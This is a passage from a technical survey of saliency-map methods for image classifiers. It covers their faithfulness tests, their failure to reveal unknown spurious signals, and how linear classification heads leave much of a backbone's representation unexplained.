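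Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have learned the rule from its maps. Networks such as VGG-16 showed the same pattern, and using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds lowered the worst scores further. These tasks are far simpler than real ones, so Kim and colleagues regard the scores as a rough upper limit on what to expect in practice.

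The plain gradient passes the randomization tests but fails here even on the easy rules. These results are compatible because a map can depend on the network's weights and still put most of its saliency in the wrong place.

### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

People often want a saliency map because they suspect that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps reveal such shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

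To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the signal, they called the network "spurious". For comparison networks, this share had to stay below 10% for every signal. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

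A user who already suspected the tag or the stripes could use the maps to confirm that suspicion, if the image contained the signal and the map was for the class linked to it. The background blur was much harder to detect. The methods also raised false alarms by highlighting the signal for networks that did not use it.

The methods failed when the user did not know the spurious signal. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this case with images that did not contain the signal, since someone who has never thought of hospital tags has no reason to pick an image with one. On these images, the maps of spurious and normal networks were too similar to raise suspicion. This is expected because a map can only distribute saliency over what is in the picture, so even a faithful map cannot highlight a hospital tag in an X-ray without one.

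They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, using SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the predictions. Without a warning about possible spurious signals, none of the explanations helped them spot a defective classifier. With a warning, there was evidence that the concept scores helped, but only when the signal was visible, and there was no such evidence for the other explanations. SmoothGrad maps did not help even the participants who had been warned, which is probably the most damaging result for saliency maps in this literature.

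*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from spurious and normal networks when the signal is unknown, but argues that some of these explanations may be effective.

### Comparison with radiologists

Doctors can mark where a disease is visible on a chest X-ray, which gives another standard for judging the maps. One comparison tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, with ensembles of 30 convolutional networks each. Two radiologists outlined ten findings to serve as the correct answer, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark.

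Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 network generally located the findings best. The study measured overlap as the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap with the correct outlines was 24.0% lower than the human benchmark's. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often.

The averages combine findings with very different results. Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but more than twice as high for consolidation, where air spaces in the lung fill with fluid or other material. It did worst on small findings and those with elongated or irregular shapes, as expected from a coarse grid.

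A poor match with a radiologist doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. The networks were very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The map may have been wrong, or the networks may have recognised these patients by something else in the image, which a developer would want a map to reveal. A localisation test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

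### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these failures do not depend on the choice of benchmark. The result applies to methods that are complete (the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps). Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both. The models must come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

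Under these assumptions, using the map to infer how the model behaves can be no better than guessing at random. This applies to questions such as how the output responds to small changes in the input and whether the model uses a spurious feature.

A complete method can give a pixel the same score in two models that respond differently when the pixel changes. If an image has one pixel, which is white (1), the baseline can be a black pixel (0). Model F's output equals the pixel's value. Model G's output rises from 0 to 2 as the pixel brightens to 0.5, then falls linearly to 1 as the pixel becomes white. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, so every complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in both models. But darkening the pixel to 0.9 lowers F's output to 0.9 and raises G's to 1.2, so a user cannot predict from the score whether the output will fall or rise.

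Running the model once on the darker image answers the question. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly, which can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

The theorems show that a map can fail in this way, not that it usually does for trained classifiers. They also don't cover every method. The plain gradient, for example, is linear but not complete, and for this question it gives the right answer, a slope of 1 for F and −2 for G.

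### Where the tests stood in August 2026

Most of the tests above used convolutional networks, but many current backbones are transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on the convolutional ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrids. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout and always explained the predicted class.

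The methods that located objects best on one network were often not the best on another. The average correlation between the rankings for two networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and the larger of two EfficientViT models, it was 0.17. So a developer can't use scores on ResNet-50 to choose a method for a transformer.

Grad-CAM illustrates the problem and also shows how easily a metric can make a method look better than it is. The pointing game counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside a box around the object. A stricter score measures how much of the map's total saliency lies within the object's exact outline.

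| Network | Highest point inside the box | Share of the map on the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM has a perfect pointing score on Swin-B, although about half of its saliency lies off the object. The boxes are large and usually central, so even a random point lands inside 61% of the time. On the stricter score, VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks, and no tested method exceeded 0.60 on any of them.

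Both scores show a real collapse on EfficientViT. This model uses linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention and gives every location information from the whole image. Its last feature maps are much flatter than Swin-B's, and Grad-CAM's peak often misses the object.

The maps scored worst on faithfulness correlation, the direct measure of faithfulness. It alters random sets of pixels and checks whether altering sets with more saliency changes the output more. Across all methods and networks, the average values lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the values for single images varied by about 0.23 around these averages. There was no statistically significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). Each set contained 224 of the 50,176 pixels in an image, less than half a percent, which may be too few to change the output by more than noise. Nishankar and colleagues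 limit their conclusion to this standard setting, with 20 sets per image.

Stability was a poor measure of faithfulness. Attention rollout's maps hardly changed when the image changed slightly, but they were nearly flat and located objects badly. Grad-CAM++ was stable on ResNet-50 but extremely unstable on ViT-B/16, where its maps for a few images changed enormously. More computation didn't help much either. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM, but its localisation and stability were not correspondingly better.

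Nishankar and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for transformers without linear attention. This recommendation is reasonable for finding objects but less well supported for faithfulness, because the benchmark has no faithfulness measure that reliably separates the methods. The benchmark also takes absolute values of all scores, which removes the distinction between regions that count for the class and regions that count against it, and it doesn't test maps of a second class.

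### Does the map change with the class?

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They chose photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories, made maps for one category in each, and showed them to 43 online workers. The workers identified the category correctly 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, slightly worse than guessing, and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. So Grad-CAM clearly added information about the class, but far from enough for a reliable answer.

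Software discards some of the information when it prepares the map for display. In the toy model, the gradient is (0, 0, −1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 2, 0) for "dog". Taking absolute values and rescaling turns both into (0, 0, 1, 0), although the third pixel is evidence against "cat" and for "dog".

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how much saliency maps for different classes overlap, without using human judges. They started with 1,000 images per network and kept those that the network classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, then calculated the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. Two random maps would share about 5% of these pixels. A method passed on a given network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

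| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Williamson and colleagues describe the maps of many popular methods as nearly identical for different classes. Their examples support this for some images, but failing their test doesn't mean that the maps are nearly identical, because a method can fail with an overlap of 60%. The results also depend on the layer. On DenseNet, every method passed with the last convolutional layer, where few channels are active at a time, but only Score-CAM and CASE passed with a normalisation layer slightly closer to the head.

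High overlap isn't always a fault. The two most probable classes for one photograph were "green lizard" and "American chameleon", and most of the evidence for either must lie on the same animal. It would be more worrying if maps for "airplane" and "barbell" coincided. A sensible map for the predicted class can mislead a developer, who may take it as support for the prediction without learning that the map for a wrong class looks just as sensible.

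### Mapping the difference between two classes

An obvious remedy is to leave out the evidence that the classes share. Suppose a network has one channel for thick fur, with a 2 in the top-left cell of a 2×2 grid, and one for blue eyes, with a 1 in the bottom-right cell. All other cells are zero. The head's weights are 4 for fur and 3 for eyes in the class "husky", and 4 and 1 in the class "malamute". The class activation maps are then:

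| Target | Top-left (fur) | Bottom-right (eyes) |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 8 | 3 |
| Malamute | 8 | 1 |
| Husky minus malamute | 0 | 2 |

Both ordinary maps are brightest on the fur, which doesn't distinguish the breeds. The map of the difference shows only the eyes. Finer-CAM also maps the difference, but it multiplies the second class's logit by an adjustable factor. With a factor of 0.5, the fur would score 4 and the eyes 2.5, so some of the shared evidence stays visible.

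CASE reaches a similar result by another route. It looks up which classes the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients at the chosen layer and removes from the target's gradient everything that points in the same direction:

g′ = g − (g·c / |c|²)·c,

where g is the target's gradient and c is the average gradient of the confused classes. If malamute is the only confused class in the example, the weights of (4, 3) for husky become about (−0.47, 1.88). The fur then scores below zero, a ReLU removes it, and the eyes remain.

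CASE was the only method to pass on all four networks, but it removes shared evidence by design, so a test of overlap favours it. Its faithfulness results are more informative. Williamson and colleagues hid the most salient pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On ResNet the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM produced significantly larger drops than CASE. Separating the classes therefore reduced faithfulness only slightly on most networks, though the pixels that distinguish two classes are not always the ones that most affect the probability.

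A contrastive map is narrower than an ordinary one because it shows only what favors one class over another. The husky's fur is missing from the contrastive map, yet without it the network might not have given any dog class a high score. The fur may well reappear if the user compares "husky" with "tabby cat" instead. The map needs a label that names both classes, or a reader will assume the missing fur was irrelevant.

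### A wrong map and a silent one

In the failures above, the maps misrepresent what the classifier used for a class. A guided backpropagation map that stays the same after the class scores become random is wrong about "junco", and a SMERF map that highlights a box is wrong if only the letter decides the label. Better methods can at least partly correct such errors.

A map can also be correct for its class and show nothing about the rest of what the network computed. The fourth pixel of the toy model determines h3, one of the three numbers in the representation, but neither logit uses h3. Integrated Gradients therefore gives this pixel a score of 0 for "cat", for "dog" and for the difference between them. All three scores are correct, so a more faithful method would not make the pixel appear.

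## Why do the maps cover only the classes of the end task?

The missing fourth pixel is a small example of a general problem raised by Giulivi and Boracchi. They argue that both gradient and perturbation methods can explain a prediction only in terms of the classes in the model's own training task, even if its backbone learned from far more varied images. Lin and colleagues make the same point about CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained on it has maps for only those ten classes.

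### The tiger example

Giulivi and Boracchi give the example of a cat/dog classifier with CLIP as its backbone. The classifier has no "tiger" output and will probably label a photograph of a tiger "cat", because CLIP places cats and tigers close together. A person would explain the mistake by saying that both animals are felines.

No available map can show whether a model represents a tiger as a feline or responds to its striped fur. The user can ask for a map for "cat", a map for "dog" or a map of the difference. The "cat" map may well cover the whole tiger, but it might also cover the whole animal if the image showed a house cat in the same pose.

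This is a thought experiment, and Giulivi and Boracchi don't report training such a classifier or counting how often it calls tigers cats. But whether the classifier called the tiger a cat or a dog, there would still be no map for "feline".

### What a linear head does to the maps

For a linear head, a short calculation shows where the limitation comes from. Let h be the representation and s the list of logits:

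s = W·h + b.

For each class c, the matrix W has a row of weights w_c and b has a constant b_c. The logit of class c is s_c = w_c·h + b_c.

A gradient method needs the slope of this logit with respect to pixel i. By the chain rule, it is

∂s_c/∂x_i = w_c · ∂h/∂x_i,

where ∂h/∂x_i lists the slopes of all the numbers in the representation. A perturbation method hides some pixels, which changes the representation by Δh and the logit by

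Δs_c = w_c · Δh.

Both families therefore multiply the change in the representation by w_c. If the product is zero for every class, the change does not appear in any class map. These changes form the null space of the head, the set of all vectors v for which W·v = 0. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) explains that adding such a vector to the input of a linear map does not change the output.

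In the toy model, the rows of W are (3, −1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 2, 0) for "dog". The null space of W is all multiples of (0, 0, 1). Turning the fourth pixel black changes h by (0, 0, −1), which is in this null space, so the pixel scores zero for both classes.

Changing most pixels of a real photograph will move h in many directions at once, but only the part of the movement outside the null space affects the logits. Suppose hiding a region changes the toy representation by (−0.2, 0, −0.9). The cat logit falls by 0.6, the same as for a change of (−0.2, 0, 0). A region can therefore have a large effect on the representation and still look faint in every class map.

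The same is true of the more elaborate methods. Integrated Gradients averages slopes, and Shapley values average differences in the score. The 2.0 that RISE gives the fourth toy pixel is only RISE's overall average. Each cell of a class activation map is w_c multiplied by the channel values in that cell, so a cell whose values lie in the null space is blank for every class. Guided backpropagation and Score-CAM follow neither formula exactly and can still highlight such a region, but the highlight doesn't reflect any effect on the class score.

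Combining the outputs doesn't help either. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that the gradient of a softmax probability is a weighted contrast between classes:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · ( ∂s_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k · ∂s_k/∂x_i ).

Every term on the right is the slope of a logit, so if all of those are zero, the result is zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest adding up the maps of all the classes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one. With the Integrated Gradients maps of the toy logits, this gives

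0.82 · (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0) + 0.18 · (0, 0, 1, 0) ≈ (1.23, 1.23, −0.23, 0),

and the fourth pixel is still missing.

A head with a hidden layer is harder to analyse because the directions that don't affect its output can vary from image to image. But its first layer is usually linear too, and a change to the head's input within that layer's null space never affects the logits.

### Counting the unused directions

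A head with C classes has C rows of weights, so its logits depend on at most C independent directions of the representation. If the representation has N numbers and N is larger than C, the head's null space has at least N − C dimensions.

| Classifier | Numbers in h | Classes | Dimensions of the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat/dog head on CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 2 | at least 510 |
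| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | at least 1,048 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | possibly 0 |

The probabilities depend on even less of h than the logits do, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. With two classes, they depend only on the difference between the logits, which depends on h only through (w_cat − w_dog)·h. The probabilities of a cat/dog classifier on CLIP therefore vary along only one direction in a 512-dimensional space. In the toy model, that direction is (3, −3, 0). Raising h1 and h2 by 0.1 each would raise both logits by 0.2 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

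The map of a single logit can therefore show pixels that don't affect the decision, which is the defect that Lerma and Lucas object to. Adding h3 to both toy logits would make the fourth pixel appear in the maps for "cat" and "dog" with a slope of 1, although that pixel still wouldn't influence which class wins. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports that a change of this kind to a VGG19 network strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but left those computed from probabilities unchanged.

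Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conjecture that the logit maps of ordinary networks still look sensible because training happens to make the logits reflect how typical an image is of each class, which is more than a classifier needs to choose between classes. If they are right, a logit map may show a little more than the decision, but only in relation to the listed classes.

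### Is there anything in the unused part?

A large null space matters little unless something of interest varies inside it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested how much of an image can change without affecting the class scores. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, of which 1,000 are the logits and the rest are not used for classification. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19.

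Researchers combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second image, but its 1,000 logits exactly matched those of the first. An optimisation procedure produced approximately the same result for ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards. A classifier would not normally be given these constructed images, so the results show what class scores can miss, but not what they usually miss.

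Research on detecting unfamiliar images gives evidence from ordinary photographs. A detector of this kind has to notice when a picture belongs to none of the classifier's classes. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a score called NuSA, which measures how much of the representation lies outside the null space:

NuSA(h) = √(‖h‖² − ‖h_null‖²) / ‖h‖,

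where h_null is the part of h inside the null space and ‖h‖ is the length of h. For the toy image, the score is 0.75. If the fourth pixel turns black, it rises to 1, while both logits stay put.

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared how well such scores separate photographs of textures from ImageNet photographs on BiT, a convolutional network with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random texture photograph as more unfamiliar than a random ImageNet photograph, so guessing gives 50%. NuSA reached 95.5%, and the best method that used only logits or probabilities reached 86.9%. The texture photographs evidently differ from ImageNet photographs in a part of the representation that no class map covers. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) likewise describes a related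 score from *ViM* as using information lost in the projection to the logits.

NuSA lost its advantage on photographs of plant and animal species, where methods based on logits did clearly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fine distinctions between species, which make it useful to know which class an image resembles. The null space therefore contains useful information, but how much that information matters depends on the task.

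### Dimensions do not measure information

The directions of a representation don't carry equal amounts of information, so a cat/dog classifier doesn't necessarily ignore 511/512, or 99.8%, of what CLIP encodes. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) proposes that the space of CLIP and similar models splits into directions that matter for tasks and directions of shared, meaningless noise. Most of the images that it checked for strong activity in the noise directions were placeholders for pictures that were no longer available. A map that leaves out such directions therefore loses little information.

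A single direction can mix several properties. For example, the direction that separates cats from dogs might vary with ear shape, body size and whether the photograph was taken indoors. A map of the class score adds the effects of these properties together without distinguishing them.

A vision transformer also discards some information before it forms a representation. It starts by applying a linear map to each patch, and this map has its own null space. In a small transformer with patches of 32×32 pixels, the map turns 3,072 colour values into 384 numbers, and *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* finds a null space of 2,688 dimensions. For the base model with 16×16 patches, the null space has only 2 dimensions. No head or saliency method can recover what this first step discards, so it shouldn't count as something class maps leave unexplained.

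### When the null space is empty

An ImageNet head on a 512-number representation has 1,000 rows of weights and 512 columns. If 512 of the rows are linearly independent, the null space contains only the zero vector, so every change in the representation alters at least one logit and the argument from the null space fails. There is still no map for "feline", because ImageNet has no such class.

A third class in the toy model shows what is missing. Suppose that h3 responds to water, and the head gains the output

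bird = h1 + h3.

The null space is now empty because h3 affects the bird logit. With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients map for "bird" is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1). The fourth pixel now appears as evidence for "bird" along with the first two pixels, but the map doesn't show that it represents water.

A user could separate it out, because

h3 = bird − cat/3 − dog/6.

Applying the same combination to the three maps gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which is the map for water. In general, if the null space of W contains only the zero vector, any direction of the representation is a combination of the rows of W, and methods such as Integrated Gradients can build its map from the class maps. But to find the coefficients, the user must already know which direction stands for water. The head's outputs are labelled only with the classes, so the user has no named score for anything else.

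If the class list is broad enough, one can sometimes combine classes into a score for a concept that has no class of its own. ImageNet has classes for tigers, lions and several kinds of domestic cat, and the sum of their probabilities can serve as the target for "feline". A cat/dog head has only two outputs, which is too few to do this.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's full set of logits alone. When the classifier had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, a viewer might mistake the reconstruction for the original at a quick glance. The generator has learned what photographs look like and probably fills in some of the detail itself, but the logits must still contain far more information than which class scored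 highest. This is compatible with Jacobsen and colleagues' construction of different images with the same logits, since artificial images can share logits even where ordinary photographs have different ones.

### A different target with the same methods

Neither formula for the linear head is specific to classes. Both contain w_c only because the target function is a class's logit. If the target in the original toy model is h3 instead, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and occlusion all return (0, 0, 0, 1), so all three methods can show the fourth pixel.

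Lin and colleagues state that a perturbation method works with any target function that software can evaluate, while a gradient method also needs the function to be differentiable. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the change of target as a "wrapper", a small function around the model that returns one number, which any standard method can then explain. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a chosen output, and its objective accepts either a class or the whole representation as the target. For one photograph, a transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. Changing the target from one class to the other, with all other settings fixed, moved the mask to a visibly different part of the scene.

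Object detectors forced researchers to change the target, because a detector has no single class score for an image. It proposes many boxes, each with a position, a probability for every class and sometimes an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object at all. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to this situation and called the result D-RISE. The user specifies a detection to explain, such as a certain box with the label "dog". D-RISE hides random parts of the image as RISE does, runs the detector and compares each proposed box with the specified one:

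similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness.

Box overlap is the same measure as in the comparison with radiologists. Class similarity is the cosine between the two boxes' lists of class probabilities. The highest similarity of any proposal becomes the mask's weight. If one proposal has factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.5, 1 and 0.9, multiplying them gives similarities of 0.36 and 0.45, so the mask's weight is 0.45. The map is the weighted sum of the masks, as before.

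With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds to make a map for the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Some maps highlighted areas outside the detected box, such as the ski poles for a detection of skis and the tap for a sink. The specified box doesn't have to come from the detector, so D-RISE can also make a map for an object that the detector missed.

Petsiuk and colleagues doubt that gradient methods would work here. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps they tried were poor, and they argue that a missed object gives a gradient method no output to differentiate. But the gradient methods explained only the class probability of a detection, while D-RISE explained the full similarity, so the comparison is weak evidence that gradients themselves are the problem.

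D-RISE shows that the target of a saliency map can be replaced, but its own target is still limited to the detector's classes because its similarity score compares class probabilities. A detector without a "feline" class therefore gets no "feline" map. Producing one requires a target computed from the model's representation and a way to specify what "feline" means in that representation.

Choosing the region to hide by its meaning doesn't do this. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas and Nair, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find a named concept in an image, hides it and records how another model's output changes. The method works for captioning and for segmenting satellite images, so it isn't tied to class scores. Applied to the cat/dog classifier, it could measure how much hiding the feline parts of a picture changes the "cat" score. The region would then have a name, but the target would still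 be the "cat" score, and anything in the null space of the head would still have no effect on it.

### When a class map is the right answer

Many users want to know only why a classifier made its decision. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is another class. Both questions are about the decision, and changing the fourth toy pixel could not change the label of any image. Including that pixel in the map would therefore hinder a developer who is checking what the classifier relies on.

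The same defence applies to the tiger. A faithful map of the cat logit minus the dog logit would locate everything that made the classifier prefer "cat". Giulivi and Boracchi say that a map for "feline" would explain the mistake, but that also requires showing that the head uses the concept. The map shows only where CLIP's representation resembles "feline", and the head may not use that resemblance. If q is the direction that stands for "feline", adding q to the representation changes the gap between the logits by q·(w_cat − w_dog). If this product is zero, making the representation more feline doesn't move the classifier towards "cat" over "dog", however bright the tiger is in the map.

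The defence holds for one head at a time. Suppose h3 in the original toy model responds to snow, and another developer trains a new head on the same backbone to separate wolves from dogs. If most of the wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, the new head may give h3 a large weight, and the fourth pixel will then help decide the label. The second developer could not have foreseen this from the original maps for "cat" and "dog", even though those maps were correct.

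## How much of the representation do class maps leave out?

The maps for "cat" and "dog" show only what the head uses from the representation, so how much they leave out depends on how much else the representation contains. The evidence suggests that a small head on a frozen, broadly trained backbone leaves a great deal unused. A network trained end to end on the same classes probably leaves less unused at its last layer, because training has already removed some of the information that isn't needed to distinguish the classes.

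### What linear probes can read

A linear probe is a linear layer trained on a frozen representation to predict a property such as an object's colour. It has the same form as a head, but it is used to find out what the representation contains. In the original toy model, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) recovers h3 exactly, although no class map shows it.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested whether backbones encode the positions of objects. They generated 20,000 drawings, each showing four people and two animals. Each figure has a horizontal position and a depth, giving 12 known position values per drawing. The base version of DINOv3 represents a drawing as 768 numbers. Probes trained on these numbers for half of the drawings predicted the positions in the other half with an average R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is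 no better than always guessing the mean. A cat/dog head on this backbone would have no output for any of these positions.

However, an untrained copy of DINOv3 with random weights reached 0.33, and 0.66 once the researchers tuned the probe's regularisation penalty. Even a random network computes hundreds of functions of the image, and a weighted sum of enough functions like these can approximate almost any smooth quantity. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a backbone has learned something. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is more informative. It was widest for the animals, which are small in the drawings. On them, the trained network scored 0.87 and the untrained one 0.17 without the tuning.

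Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the 768 numbers from the 12 positions, to measure how much of the representation the positions take up. The positions accounted for 18% of the variance in DINOv3's representation, compared with 2% for the untrained copy. Across six transformers, including CLIP, DINOv2 and DeiT (which was trained on ImageNet labels), the share was 14.5 to 23.5 percentage points higher than in each model's own untrained copy. The largest DINOv3 model they tested predicted the positions better than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), but the positions accounted for less of its variance (17% against 26%). Bigger backbones seem to add other content faster than they add detail about any one set of properties.

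The same measurements give a rough lower limit on how much class maps leave out. In one of the two styles, the 12 directions in which DINOv3's representation varies most account for 61% of its variance. A linear head with 12 classes depends on at most 12 directions, so at least 39% of the variance can't affect its logits, whatever the classes are. For a cat/dog head, that share is at least as large and probably much larger. This limit holds only for these drawings, and some of the variance may not be useful.

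Probes for texture and depth work the same way. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained probes to classify textures from early, middle and deep layers of several models. Accuracy peaked in the last layer for all but one model. But the probes failed on other texture datasets, so they had not learned a general representation of texture. To predict depth from CLIP, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) divides the range of distances into 256 bins. A linear layer scores the bins for each pixel, and the predicted depth is the average of the bins' distances, weighted by their probabilities.

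### Channels that match concepts nobody labelled

Some researchers examine the channels of a network instead of training a probe for each property. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) describes Network Dissection, an influential early method that matches single channels of a convolutional network to a fixed list of visual concepts. The list includes whole objects, materials, textures, colours, and parts such as heads and legs. The network has no separate output for many of these concepts. For example, a pedestrian detector may have channels for body parts although it reports only pedestrians. Because Network Dissection examines one channel at a time, it misses concepts that the network spreads over several.

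Wang, Lee and Qi looked for categories broader than the training labels in *HINT*. They took networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include individual dog breeds, and used a dictionary of word relations to group the classes into categories such as "canine", "carnivore" and "mammal". For each category, HINT uses gradients to find the relevant cells in a layer's feature maps, then trains a linear classifier to separate these cells from all others.

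In VGG-19, the "mammal" classifier's F1 score rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.11, 0.46 and 0.66 in successively deeper layers, and to about 0.8 in the deepest one tested. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. One channel, number 445, contributed strongly to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal", "carnivore" and "canine". So a network can form something like the "feline" concept in the tiger example without being trained on that label.

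However, a channel doesn't always correspond to a single word. Another channel contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to car wheels. HINT's categories are also combinations of classes that the network already outputs, so summed class probabilities can represent "mammal", just as they can "feline". HINT is therefore weak evidence that class maps for the full ImageNet head omit much, but stronger evidence that they do for a cat/dog head on the same frozen layers.

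### What training on labels removes

When the labels shape the backbone itself, there may be less left over. The clearest case is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported for three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets, including ImageNet. Developers often continue training after a network classifies every training image correctly, since the loss can still fall. In this late phase, four things happen together:

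- The representations of all training images in a class shrink towards one point, the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances and equal angles from one another, as far apart as possible. With three classes, they end up 120° apart as seen from their common centre.
- The head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes a choice of the nearest class mean.

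If the collapse were complete, a cat on a sofa and a cat in a tree would have the same representation, and no probe could distinguish them. The representations of two training images would differ only if their class means differed. Because the head's weights line up with those means, every such difference would change some logit, and none would lie in the null space.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on the test images. They give the example of ten kinds of image sorted into "animals" and "objects". If the network mapped every image to one of two points, a classifier using those points could correctly name at most two of the ten kinds. They also trained networks on two broad classes and then fine-tuned them on the finer ones. The more the training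 images had collapsed, the worse the fine-tuned network did.

Representations that appear to have collapsed can still contain much more information than the training labels. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 until its representations seemed to have collapsed into five points. Complete collapse would have limited accuracy on the original ten classes to 50%. They then split each pair's representations into two clusters, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. It identified the original classes of the test images with 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

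The leftover variation was therefore tiny but held a lot of information, so measuring the omission by variance alone would understate it. However, airplanes and dogs look very different, and subtler properties, such as an animal's pose, may not be preserved as well.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether training makes properties irrelevant to the label harder to decode. They generated images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to classify the images by one of these properties. Probes decoded the target property more accurately after training than before, unless accuracy was already at its maximum. They decoded the other two properties less accurately than in an untrained network, but still better than chance.

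Training also suppressed some properties relevant to the classes when another property was easier to learn. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in some layers of AlexNet shape was harder to decode than before training.

Tendle and Hasan (2021), in *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations*, argue that training with labels pulls images of the same class together and so discards what distinguishes them. They report that backbones trained without labels transferred slightly better to very different images than backbones trained with labels. However, they fine-tuned the backbones, which changes the representations, so this result is weak evidence about what the original representations contained.

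### Frozen backbones and networks trained end to end

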